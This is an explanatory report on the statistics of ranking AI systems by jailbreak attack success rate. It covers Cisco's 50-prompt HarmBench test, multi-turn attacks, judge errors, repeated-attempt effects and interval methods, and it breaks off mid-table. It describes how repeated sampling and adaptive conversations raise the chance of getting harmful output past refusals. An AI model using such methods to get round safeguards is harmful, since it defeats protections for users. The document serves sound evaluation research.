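# Ranking AI systems by attack success rate when each is tested on few prompts

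## What a ranking by attack success rate claims

Attack success rate measures how often an AI system produces harmful output when someone tries to make it do so. A tester sends the system a set of harmful requests, usually reworked to get past its refusals, and reports the share that succeeded. Security companies and researchers use this rate to compare systems, often ranking them from lowest to highest, with the lowest first.

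Many of these tests are small. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier evaluations for *HarmBench*, their public collection of harmful requests, and found that most used fewer than 100 different requests. With so few, a system's rate depends partly on which requests the tester happened to pick, and its rank can too. Statisticians have long worked on the same problem in league tables of hospitals, surgeons and schools, where a surgeon with few patients can land at the top or bottom by luck.

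### Terms

An attack prompt is a request with which a tester tries to get output that an AI system should refuse, such as instructions for building a phishing website. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple program that searches for phrases of refusal, or another AI system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes a prompt and the system's response and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the average of those ones and zeros:

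attack success rate = (number of prompts judged a success) / n

Here n is the denominator, the number of attack prompts on which the system's rate rests.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the denominator usually counts the attacker's goals, not the attempts. A tester may try dozens of wordings of one harmful request and record a single success if any of them works. *HarmBench* uses a formula that counts individual inputs, so the same term can refer to different fractions in different tests. Rates are comparable only if the systems faced the same number of tries and were judged by the same standard.

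The true rate is the probability of success over the population of prompts that the tester wants the test to represent. Nobody observes it, and the attack success rate is an estimate of it from the prompts tested. To specify the true rate, Chouldechova and colleagues require a definition of what counts as undesirable output, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and a statement of the attack conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. Changing any of these changes the true rate.

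### The Cisco test of January 2025

In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested six systems to compare DeepSeek R1, a new model from a Chinese start-up, with its American competitors. They picked 50 prompts uniformly at random from the 400 text requests in HarmBench and ran an automated attack algorithm on them. An attack counted as successful if the algorithm found any way to get the harmful output. The researchers set each system's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to 0. A program detected refusals, and people checked the successes. The assessment cost less than $50, which may partly explain why small tests are common. The report came out on 31 January, according to Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*.

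| System | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% |

Cisco's text states only DeepSeek R1's rate, 100%, and shows the other rates in a chart, and some journalists misreported them. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 96% for Llama, 86% for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini, and 26% for both o1-preview and Claude. The Claude figure cannot be right, because SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts the four systems other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%, and Claude is the only one of the four whose rate could be 36%.

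ITPro's own breakdown also supports this. It has Claude failing on 87.5% of the cybercrime prompts and on an average of 26.24% in the other categories. If eight of the 50 prompts were about cybercrime, Claude failed on seven of those and about eleven of the other 42, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives the same figures for Llama and o1-preview but attributes the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", apparently mixing up the names GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

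Newer models have replaced all six systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by May 2026 Cisco was testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that this test used roughly 30,000 single-message prompts across 15 systems, and that Cisco's chart of the results showed approximate 95% margins of error. The 2025 counts don't show how any system now on offer would perform, so this report uses them only for example calculations.

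### How much a count out of 50 varies

Suppose a system's true attack success rate is 30%. The number of successes on 50 randomly chosen prompts follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 15, but only about 12% of samples would have exactly 15 successes. About 33% would have 13 or fewer, and about 22% would have 18 or more. The results for o1-preview (13) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18) would both be unremarkable for a system with a true rate of 30%.

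The standard error puts a size on this variation. It is the standard deviation of the observed rate over repeated samples, and for scores of 0 and 1 the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate. Strictly, p should be the true rate, but since nobody knows that, the tester puts in the observed one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, p is 0.36 and n is 50. The product 0.36 × 0.64 is 0.2304, division by 50 gives 0.004608, and the square root is 0.068. The standard error is therefore 6.8 percentage points, or a little over three prompts. Claude's count is five prompts above o1-preview's, and o1-preview's count has a standard error of about three prompts as well.

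The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts, 200 in this case. The formula fails when the observed success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. For DeepSeek R1, which had 50 successes in 50 attempts, it gives a standard error of zero, even though 50 attempts can't prove that the true rate is 100%. A tester needs other interval formulas in such cases.

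A 95% interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems had the same true rate. Both account only for sampling error. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article on household health surveys, states this limit in its definition of the interval. It also applies to attack tests, where a judge that mistakes refusals for successes will shift the measured rate however many prompts are used.

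It may seem odd to speak of luck at all when the systems ran at temperature 0 and would give much the same answers on a second run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the luck comes in. He supposes that the questions in a test are a random draw from a large, unseen "super-population" of questions, and he splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

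Variance between prompts arises because some prompts are more likely to succeed than others, so the result depends on which ones the tester drew. A system may also refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, which produces variance within a prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variance within prompts but does not reduce the total. If the answers no longer vary, each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, and because scores are 0 or 1, the variance between prompts is then the full p(1 − p).

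Miller works through a true-or-false test in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating each question cannot reduce that variance. Cisco's setting made its results easier to reproduce but not more precise as estimates of a true rate.

### Describing the test and inferring beyond it

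Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack tests to a clinical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The statement that more of these patients survived is a descriptive claim, which can be checked against the records. The statement that the treatment would help other patients is an inferential claim, which needs at least a statistical test. Calling the treatment "superior" is an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost.

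The same distinction applies to the Cisco figures. The attack succeeded on 18 of the 50 prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on 13 against o1-preview. These counts describe the test results, and only errors by the judge could make them wrong. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more vulnerable than o1-preview" is an inference about the systems' true rates. Readers of a ranking nearly always want the inference. For example, a company choosing a system for its customers cares about the prompts those customers will send, which will differ from the 50 tested.

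A ranking of six systems implies, for each of its 15 pairs, that one system has a higher true attack success rate than the other. The evidence is much stronger for some pairs than for others. Attacks succeeded on all 50 prompts against DeepSeek R1 and on 13 against o1-preview, a gap too large to plausibly come from luck with the prompts if the true rates were equal. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", but attacks on Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on 48 prompts, two fewer than on R1.

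Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". A table of success rates cannot support this causal claim, however many prompts are tested. ITPro noted at the time that there was no direct evidence for the link.

Larger comparisons also often include pairs of models whose order is weakly supported. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, re-analyses a public leaderboard of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

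### The objection that a fixed test set has no sampling error

Sampling error is not a concern for a reader who cares only about the prompts in the benchmark. HarmBench is a fixed list and the systems were tested on prompts from that list, so for this reader the prompts are not a sample of anything larger. *What's more general than a whole population?*, an article on the statistics of complete data, takes the same view of populations in general. If the data cover everyone, plain summary figures are sometimes enough, and when they are not, it is because the analyst is interested in some wider group.

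The objection holds only if nobody generalises beyond the prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that the usual error formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, and that two systems can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the broader universe. A tester who reports a significant difference on the benchmark and lets readers assume it applies to the broader universe has overstated the result.

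Even if we accept the objection, it does not apply to Cisco's test, because Cisco ran only 50 of HarmBench's 400 prompts. Quoting its rates as a system's "HarmBench score" means generalising from an eighth of the list to the whole. The standard adjustment for a sample that makes up a noticeable part of a finite list is the finite-population correction. It multiplies the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the length of the list and n is the number of prompts run. With N = 400 and n = 50, the multiplier is √(350/399), or 0.937, so the standard error shrinks by about 6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it falls from 6.8 points to 6.4. The correction removes sampling error altogether only if the tester runs all 400 prompts, and then only for statements about HarmBench.

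Most people, though, want to know about harmful requests in general, not just those in HarmBench. For that purpose, the 400 prompts are themselves a kind of sample, so the correction no longer applies. The sample is also not random. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, and several of them wrote the requests by hand with that summary as a guide. A hundred of the 400 prompts ask for copyrighted text, so copyright gets a quarter of the weight in any rate over the full list, though real attackers may care about it much less or much more.

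Miller's super-population is therefore a convenient assumption about the prompts. *Sample size determination with a pilot study* recommends the same assumption for finite populations, treating each as part of an infinite sequence of similar values. Under that assumption, the standard error measures how much a rate would change if the tester drew another 50 prompts of the same kind. It doesn't show whether prompts of that kind resemble the requests a system will receive in use. A system that refuses HarmBench's requests for song lyrics may still help with a type of fraud that the benchmark doesn't cover.

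## Giving every system the same test and the same judge

Two true rates are comparable only if they describe the same property of each system. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a sound comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the true rates are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the observed rates are sound estimates of them. In their clinical-trial example, comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would lack conceptual coherence. More patients survive two years than three on any treatment, so a larger trial would not fix the comparison. If both groups were followed for three years but the hospital missed more deaths in one of them, the comparison would be coherent but the measurement would be invalid.

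Comparing systems by attack success rate is conceptually coherent only if they are all tested on prompts from the same population, with the same number of attempts per prompt, comparable settings and one definition of success. The measurements are valid only if the prompts really are harmful and the judge's mistakes don't favour one system over another.

### Attempts per prompt

Suppose each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

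1 − (1 − p)^K

If a system refuses a prompt 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01), the prompt has a 1% chance of counting as a success after one attempt, about 40% after 50 and 98% after 392.

The figure of 392 comes from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model, and 31% for a rival attack called GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the two rates were measured. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they generated one response per prompt. The 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 31% is the chance that a single response is. The new attack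 may still be better, but these figures don't show how much of its higher rate comes from the extra attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 prompts, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. When they counted one response per prompt, the success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many prompts but raised the chance on others from almost zero to slightly above it, which can be enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

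They also borrowed 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues (2024), who had compared 17 attack methods. Chu and colleagues had sent each prompt to Llama 2 7B Chat once, without any attack, and recorded a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2.0 and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, with about 50 attempts per prompt. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but repetition alone evidently accounts for a lot of the attack's success.

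A system's 50-attempt success rate depends on how the chance of success varies between prompts, so a tester can't calculate it from the average one-attempt rate alone. Suppose attacks on System A have a 10% chance of success on every prompt, while attacks on System B always succeed on 12% of prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, A looks slightly safer, at 10% against 12%. With ten attempts, A's rate rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, while B's stays at 12%.

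Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed a reversal of this kind between two attack methods on one model. The method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate at 15. They also tested the common practice of estimating p separately for each prompt from a limited number of attempts and then applying the formula. When they extrapolated from 100 attempts to 1,000 this way, the estimates were too low, with an average error of 12 percentage points. This can happen because a prompt with p = 0.005, for example, has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, which leads the tester to estimate p as zero, but a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000. Modelling the spread of p across prompts cut the average error to under two points.

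Repeating each prompt and averaging the results can make an estimate more precise without changing the true rate being estimated. Counting a prompt as a success if any attempt works changes that rate. Even the more specific labels for such rates are ambiguous. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which at least one of several attacks works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If two attacks each work on a different half of the prompts, "Top-1" is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

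### Prompts and settings

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found studies that cut public lists of harmful requests to 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and many studies gave little or no account of how they chose them. Two papers can therefore report attack success rates on the same benchmark from different prompts. Some researchers keep only the harder prompts, which would lower the rate for any system. To compare systems fairly, a later team then has to run them all again on one selection, which takes up computing time that earlier teams saved.

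Even a shared list can produce a misleading ranking if its prompts are not harmful. One of Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts is "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in the list's political category against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and clearly be allowed for two. When a prompt is a reasonable question, a system that answers it ranks worse than one that refuses.

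Settings that papers seldom mention can also change the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 100 HarmBench prompts, changing one detail at a time. Their reference version succeeded on 77% of the prompts. Using a different chat template, the standard text that marks where each message begins and ends, gave 85%, and storing the model's internal numbers at lower precision gave 71%. A careful researcher might have used any of these three versions, and their 14-point range is wider than the 10-point gap between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Cisco's 2025 test. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%.

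This range comes from one attack on one small model, and part of it may be variation between runs, since the attack makes random choices. Still, when a tester compares rates from two papers, several such details usually differ at once.

### Single messages and whole conversations

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one message and the judge looks at one response. In a multi-turn test, the attacker reads each response and adapts over several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports both kinds of test, which Cisco ran in 2026 on 15 closed models, meaning models whose developers have not released the underlying files. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table lists nine of the models by their single-turn rate. The single-turn rates for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from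 the paper's reported differences.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Multi-turn rank among these nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 9 |
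| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 6 |

Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, moves from sixth among these nine on single-turn attacks to first on multi-turn attacks, where it had the lowest rate of all 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro moves from fourth to eighth. Cisco concludes that a single-turn rate does not reliably predict how a model holds up when the attacker can adapt. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two tests estimate different true rates, and a buyer has to decide which kind of attacker matters more.

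Most of the reordering is too large to be due to chance. The multi-turn rates are based on an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Attacks within a conversation may tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is probably between 97 and 466. Even a sample of 97 would be more than enough to distinguish Nova 2 Lite from Gemini 3 Pro, whose multi-turn rates are 65 points apart. It would not be enough to show that GPT-5.2 is safer than GPT-5.4 in conversation, because their rates differ by only about one point.

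The two Grok rows are the same model with and without reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the multi-turn attack success rate. If a ranking lists "Grok 4.1 Fast" without the setting, the model's position could be very different depending on which setting was tested.

Conley and Chang chose some of their prompts for their high success rates, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. Including prompts because they worked on certain models may also bias the ranking against those models or their close relatives. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, so the effect of judge error on the table is unknown.

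### How judge errors change a rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as one. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Among a large number of responses, the real successes add TPR × true rate to the measured rate, and the failures add FPR × (1 − true rate). So

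expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected rates are 46% for System A and 60% for System B. At a true rate of 50%, an accuracy of 80% means that TPR − FPR is 0.6, and the expected rate is half of TPR + FPR. The judge therefore has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on System A, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on System B. The table applies these rates to 100 responses from each system.

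| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

Adding prompts makes this problem worse. With 50 prompts, a tester might put a 14-point gap down to luck, but with thousands, the same gap would be statistically significant but still false. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the error either, because that accuracy is the same for every system.

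If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every system, its errors distort the ranking less. The formula can be rewritten as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate, which rises with the true rate as long as TPR is larger than FPR. The expected order is therefore correct, but the gaps between systems shrink. With the judge's error rates for System A, a true difference of ten points would appear as six, which is harder to detect in a small sample.

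There is good evidence that judges treat systems differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that the judges scoring their attacks often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also scored two Claude models with two judges, which ranked the models in opposite orders. A rule-based program gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

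Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. One judge defined success more strictly, so it gave lower attack success rates. But the gap between the judges varied from model to model and reached 24 points, so changing the judge can change the ranking.

Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a comparison by Guan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, reading its results off a chart. The comparison used 313 harmful prompts to test o1, a reasoning model, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the automated judge, attacks succeeded on about 12% of prompts against o1 and 21% against Claude, with a p-value of about 0.004. According to human labels for the same test, in Guan and colleagues' appendix, the rates were 8% and 10%, with a p-value of about 0.38. The automated judge had overstated both rates, but Claude's by much more.

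False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of the responses from a system that never complies. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula applies with the FPR in place of p, and the measured success rate would be 98% with 392 attempts per prompt. Real errors are less independent, since a judge that misreads one response will often misread similar ones. Beyer and colleagues still advise checking claimed successes by hand wherever possible, especially in tests with many attempts.

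### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the TPR and FPR, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for System A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for System B, so the false difference disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

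The correction makes the estimate less precise. Subtracting a known FPR does not affect the standard error, but dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.60 here, multiplies it by 1.67. Suppose System A had 23 successes on 50 prompts. The standard error is 7.0 percentage points for the observed rate of 46% and 11.7 for the corrected rate of 50%. A perfect judge would give the same precision as the corrected estimate with 18 prompts.

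In practice, nobody knows the TPR and FPR exactly. The tester estimates them from a calibration set, a group of responses that both people and the judge have labelled, and the error in those estimates widens the interval further. A standard approximation, in which r is the corrected rate, is

variance of r ≈ [variance of observed rate + r² × variance of TPR + (1 − r)² × variance of FPR] / (TPR − FPR)²

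The table shows the effect for System A. The last row uses a calibration set of 50 real successes and 50 real failures. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Calculation for System A, 50 prompts | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46% | 7.0 points | 32% to 60% |
| Corrected, TPR and FPR known exactly | 50% | 11.7 points | 27% to 73% |
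| Corrected, TPR and FPR estimated from 100 labelled responses | 50% | 13.5 points | 24% to 76% |

The narrowest interval in the table is the least trustworthy because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. With 100 labelled responses, running more attack prompts can't reduce the standard error of the corrected rate below 6.6 points, because the uncertainty about the judge remains.

Resampling can replace the approximation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to correct for the errors of a judge that decided whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each repetition draws a new sample of the reviewed papers, draws new values for the judge's two accuracy rates from binomial distributions, and applies the correction. After 10,000 repetitions, the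 middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method still assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every pair.

The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. This happens whenever the observed rate is below the FPR (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024), and it is a real risk for safe systems in small tests. For example, if a system has a true rate of 5% and the judge makes the same errors as on System A, about one in four tests with 50 prompts would give a negative corrected rate.

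Calibrating the judge once and using the same TPR and FPR for every system can bias the comparison between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked answers as right or wrong, but the same algebra applies to judging whether attacks succeeded. In his simulations, one model was truly five points better than another. When TPR − FPR was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared values gave a more biased comparison than making no correction. In a test with real biology questions, the shared correction identified the wrong model as better, with high confidence.

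Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model, with an interval, before trusting any correction. If the value is small, the corrected rate is unstable. If the values differ between models, the tester should not use one calibration for all of them. An interval for the difference may include zero, but that is not enough to justify a shared calibration, because a small calibration set will produce a wide interval even when the judge treats the models differently.

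For a small test, it may be easier to have people judge every response than to correct the program's rates. Six systems with 50 prompts each produce 300 final responses, while calibrating the judge with 100 labelled responses per system would require 600 labels. The manual check of successes in Cisco's 2025 test would catch most false positives, but not successes that the program missed. If the FPR is zero, the expected rate is TPR × true rate, so every rate is a little too low, and the order could still be wrong if the program missed more successes on some systems than on others. Human judges make mistakes too, and they need a written definition of success as much as a program does.

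### Testing to find failures

Many people attack AI systems to find out what can go wrong, not to compare rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that their conditions don't apply to this work, which they describe as a kind of "existence proof". One confirmed harmful response proves that the system can produce it, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing how often it happens. It therefore makes sense to try different attacks on different systems and to make more attempts wherever a weakness seems likely. These choices would make a ranking unreliable, so the success counts from such a search should not be used to rank systems.

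Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and that larger test sets would shut out researchers with small budgets. They also accept that automated judges, though flawed, are the only practical option for large experiments. A small test can still show that a new attack works if the effect is big enough, and they cite an example that used 50 prompts. That argument is sound for an attack that breaks nearly every prompt on a system previously thought secure, but it gives much less support to a ranking of several systems whose attack success rates are ten points apart.

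## Putting an interval on one system's rate

Even when every system faces the same prompts and the same judge, a success rate measured on 50 prompts is only an estimate of the true rate. An interval shows how large the error could plausibly be. Statisticians have proposed many formulas for this interval. The formulas give similar results when a test has thousands of prompts, and differ most when it has few, or when almost all attacks fail or almost all succeed.

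Four methods cover most needs. All assume that each prompt ends in success or failure and that the prompts are independent draws from one population. In the formulas, S is the number of successes, n is the denominator and p = S/n is the observed rate.

### The normal approximation

The simplest interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard error is 6.8 points, so the 95% interval is 36% plus or minus 13.3 points, or 23% to 49%.

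For DeepSeek R1, p(1 − p) is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A system with no successes gets an interval from 0% to 0%, whether it was tested on 5 prompts or 5,000. The bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because every resample of 50 successes is also 50 successes.

The interval can also extend below 0% or above 100% when the measured rate is close to either limit. With 50 prompts, this happens whenever there are one to three successes or one to three failures. Llama 3.1 405B, with 48 successes, has an interval from 91% to 101%.

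These failures matter most for the safest systems. If a system's true rate is 3%, about 22% of tests with 50 prompts would produce no successes. Each of those tests would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate in only about 78% of tests.

Coverage is erratic at less extreme rates too. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 trials, the normal interval covers a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of samples but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. The drop comes from samples with exactly six successes, which occur about 4% of the time at these true rates. Six successes give an interval that ends at 10.65%, which includes 10.6% but not 10.7%.

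More trials don't reliably improve coverage. At a true rate of 50%, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 95.1% with 17 trials and 91.9% with 40. Textbooks often allow the formula when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10, and the example with 40 trials meets that condition with 20 of each. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% with 591 trials and then falls to 79.2% with 592.

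### The Wilson interval

The normal approximation calculates the standard error at the observed rate, as if that were the true one. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, uses the standard error that each possible true rate would produce. It contains every true rate t for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in t, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

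(S + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the calculation goes as follows:

- z² is 1.96² = 3.84, and half of it is 1.92.
- The centre is (18 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84) = 19.92/53.84 = 0.370.
- The factor in square brackets is 1.96 × √50/53.84 = 0.2574.
- The last square root is √(0.36 × 0.64 + 3.84/200) = √0.2496 = 0.4996.
- The half-width is 0.2574 × 0.4996 = 0.129.
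- The interval is 0.370 ± 0.129, or 24.1% to 49.9%.

Each end of the interval is 1.96 standard errors from the observed 36%, as the definition requires. At a true rate of 24.1%, the standard error is 6.05 points, and 1.96 times that is 11.9, the distance from 24.1% to 36%. At 49.9%, the standard error is 7.07 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.9, the distance from 49.9% to 36%. The interval extends further above 36% than below it because the standard error is larger at the upper end.

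Its centre is 37%, not 36%, because the formula in effect adds nearly two successes and two failures to the data. This always moves the centre towards 50%, unlike shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the group average. The adjustment also prevents the interval from having zero width or extending below 0% or above 100%.

The Wilson interval is less reliable when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues show that for large n its coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is 0.1765/n, which is 0.35% with 50 prompts. A system at that rate has at least one success in about 16% of tests, and even one success puts the lower end of the interval at or above the true rate. For tests with exactly one success, Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower end with 0.051/n, which is 0.1% with 50 prompts.

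The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut for calculation by hand. The tester adds two successes and two failures to the data and then uses the normal formula. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this makes 20 successes out of 54, and the interval is again 24% to 50%. The upper limit can still exceed 100%, as it does for 50 successes out of 50.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, without a normal approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a 2.5% probability. Its upper end is the true rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have that probability. For 18 successes out of 50, the interval runs from 23% to 51%.

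Software calculates the ends of the interval from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The lower end is the point with 2.5% of Beta(S, n − S + 1) below it, and the upper end is the point with 97.5% of Beta(S + 1, n − S) below it. If S is 0, the lower end is 0%, and if S equals n, the upper end is 100%.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, but it gives a wider interval. At a true rate of 3% with 50 prompts, its coverage is 98%, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone insists on the guarantee.

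### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the tester believes about the true rate before the test. The data then turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution of belief after the test. A common prior is Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. The posterior is then

Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S)

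and the interval is its middle 95%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the posterior is Beta(19, 33), and the interval runs from 24% to 50%.

This Bayesian interval lets readers say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 24% and 50%, which is what most of them want to say. The other three methods don't support that statement, because their 95% is how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over repeated tests. The Bayesian statement depends on the prior, so a poor prior makes it unreliable.

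The choice between vague priors makes little difference unless a system has very few successes or very few failures. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice, and it puts more weight than the flat prior on rates near 0% and 100%. For a system with no successes on 50 prompts, the upper end of the interval is 7.0% with the flat prior and 4.9% with the Jeffreys prior. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too low in this case and replace it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, 7.1%.

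### Intervals for the six systems

The table applies three of the methods to the counts from the Cisco test. It leaves out the Bayesian interval with a flat prior because that interval matches the Wilson interval for all six systems when both are rounded to whole percentage points.

| System | Successes out of 50 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
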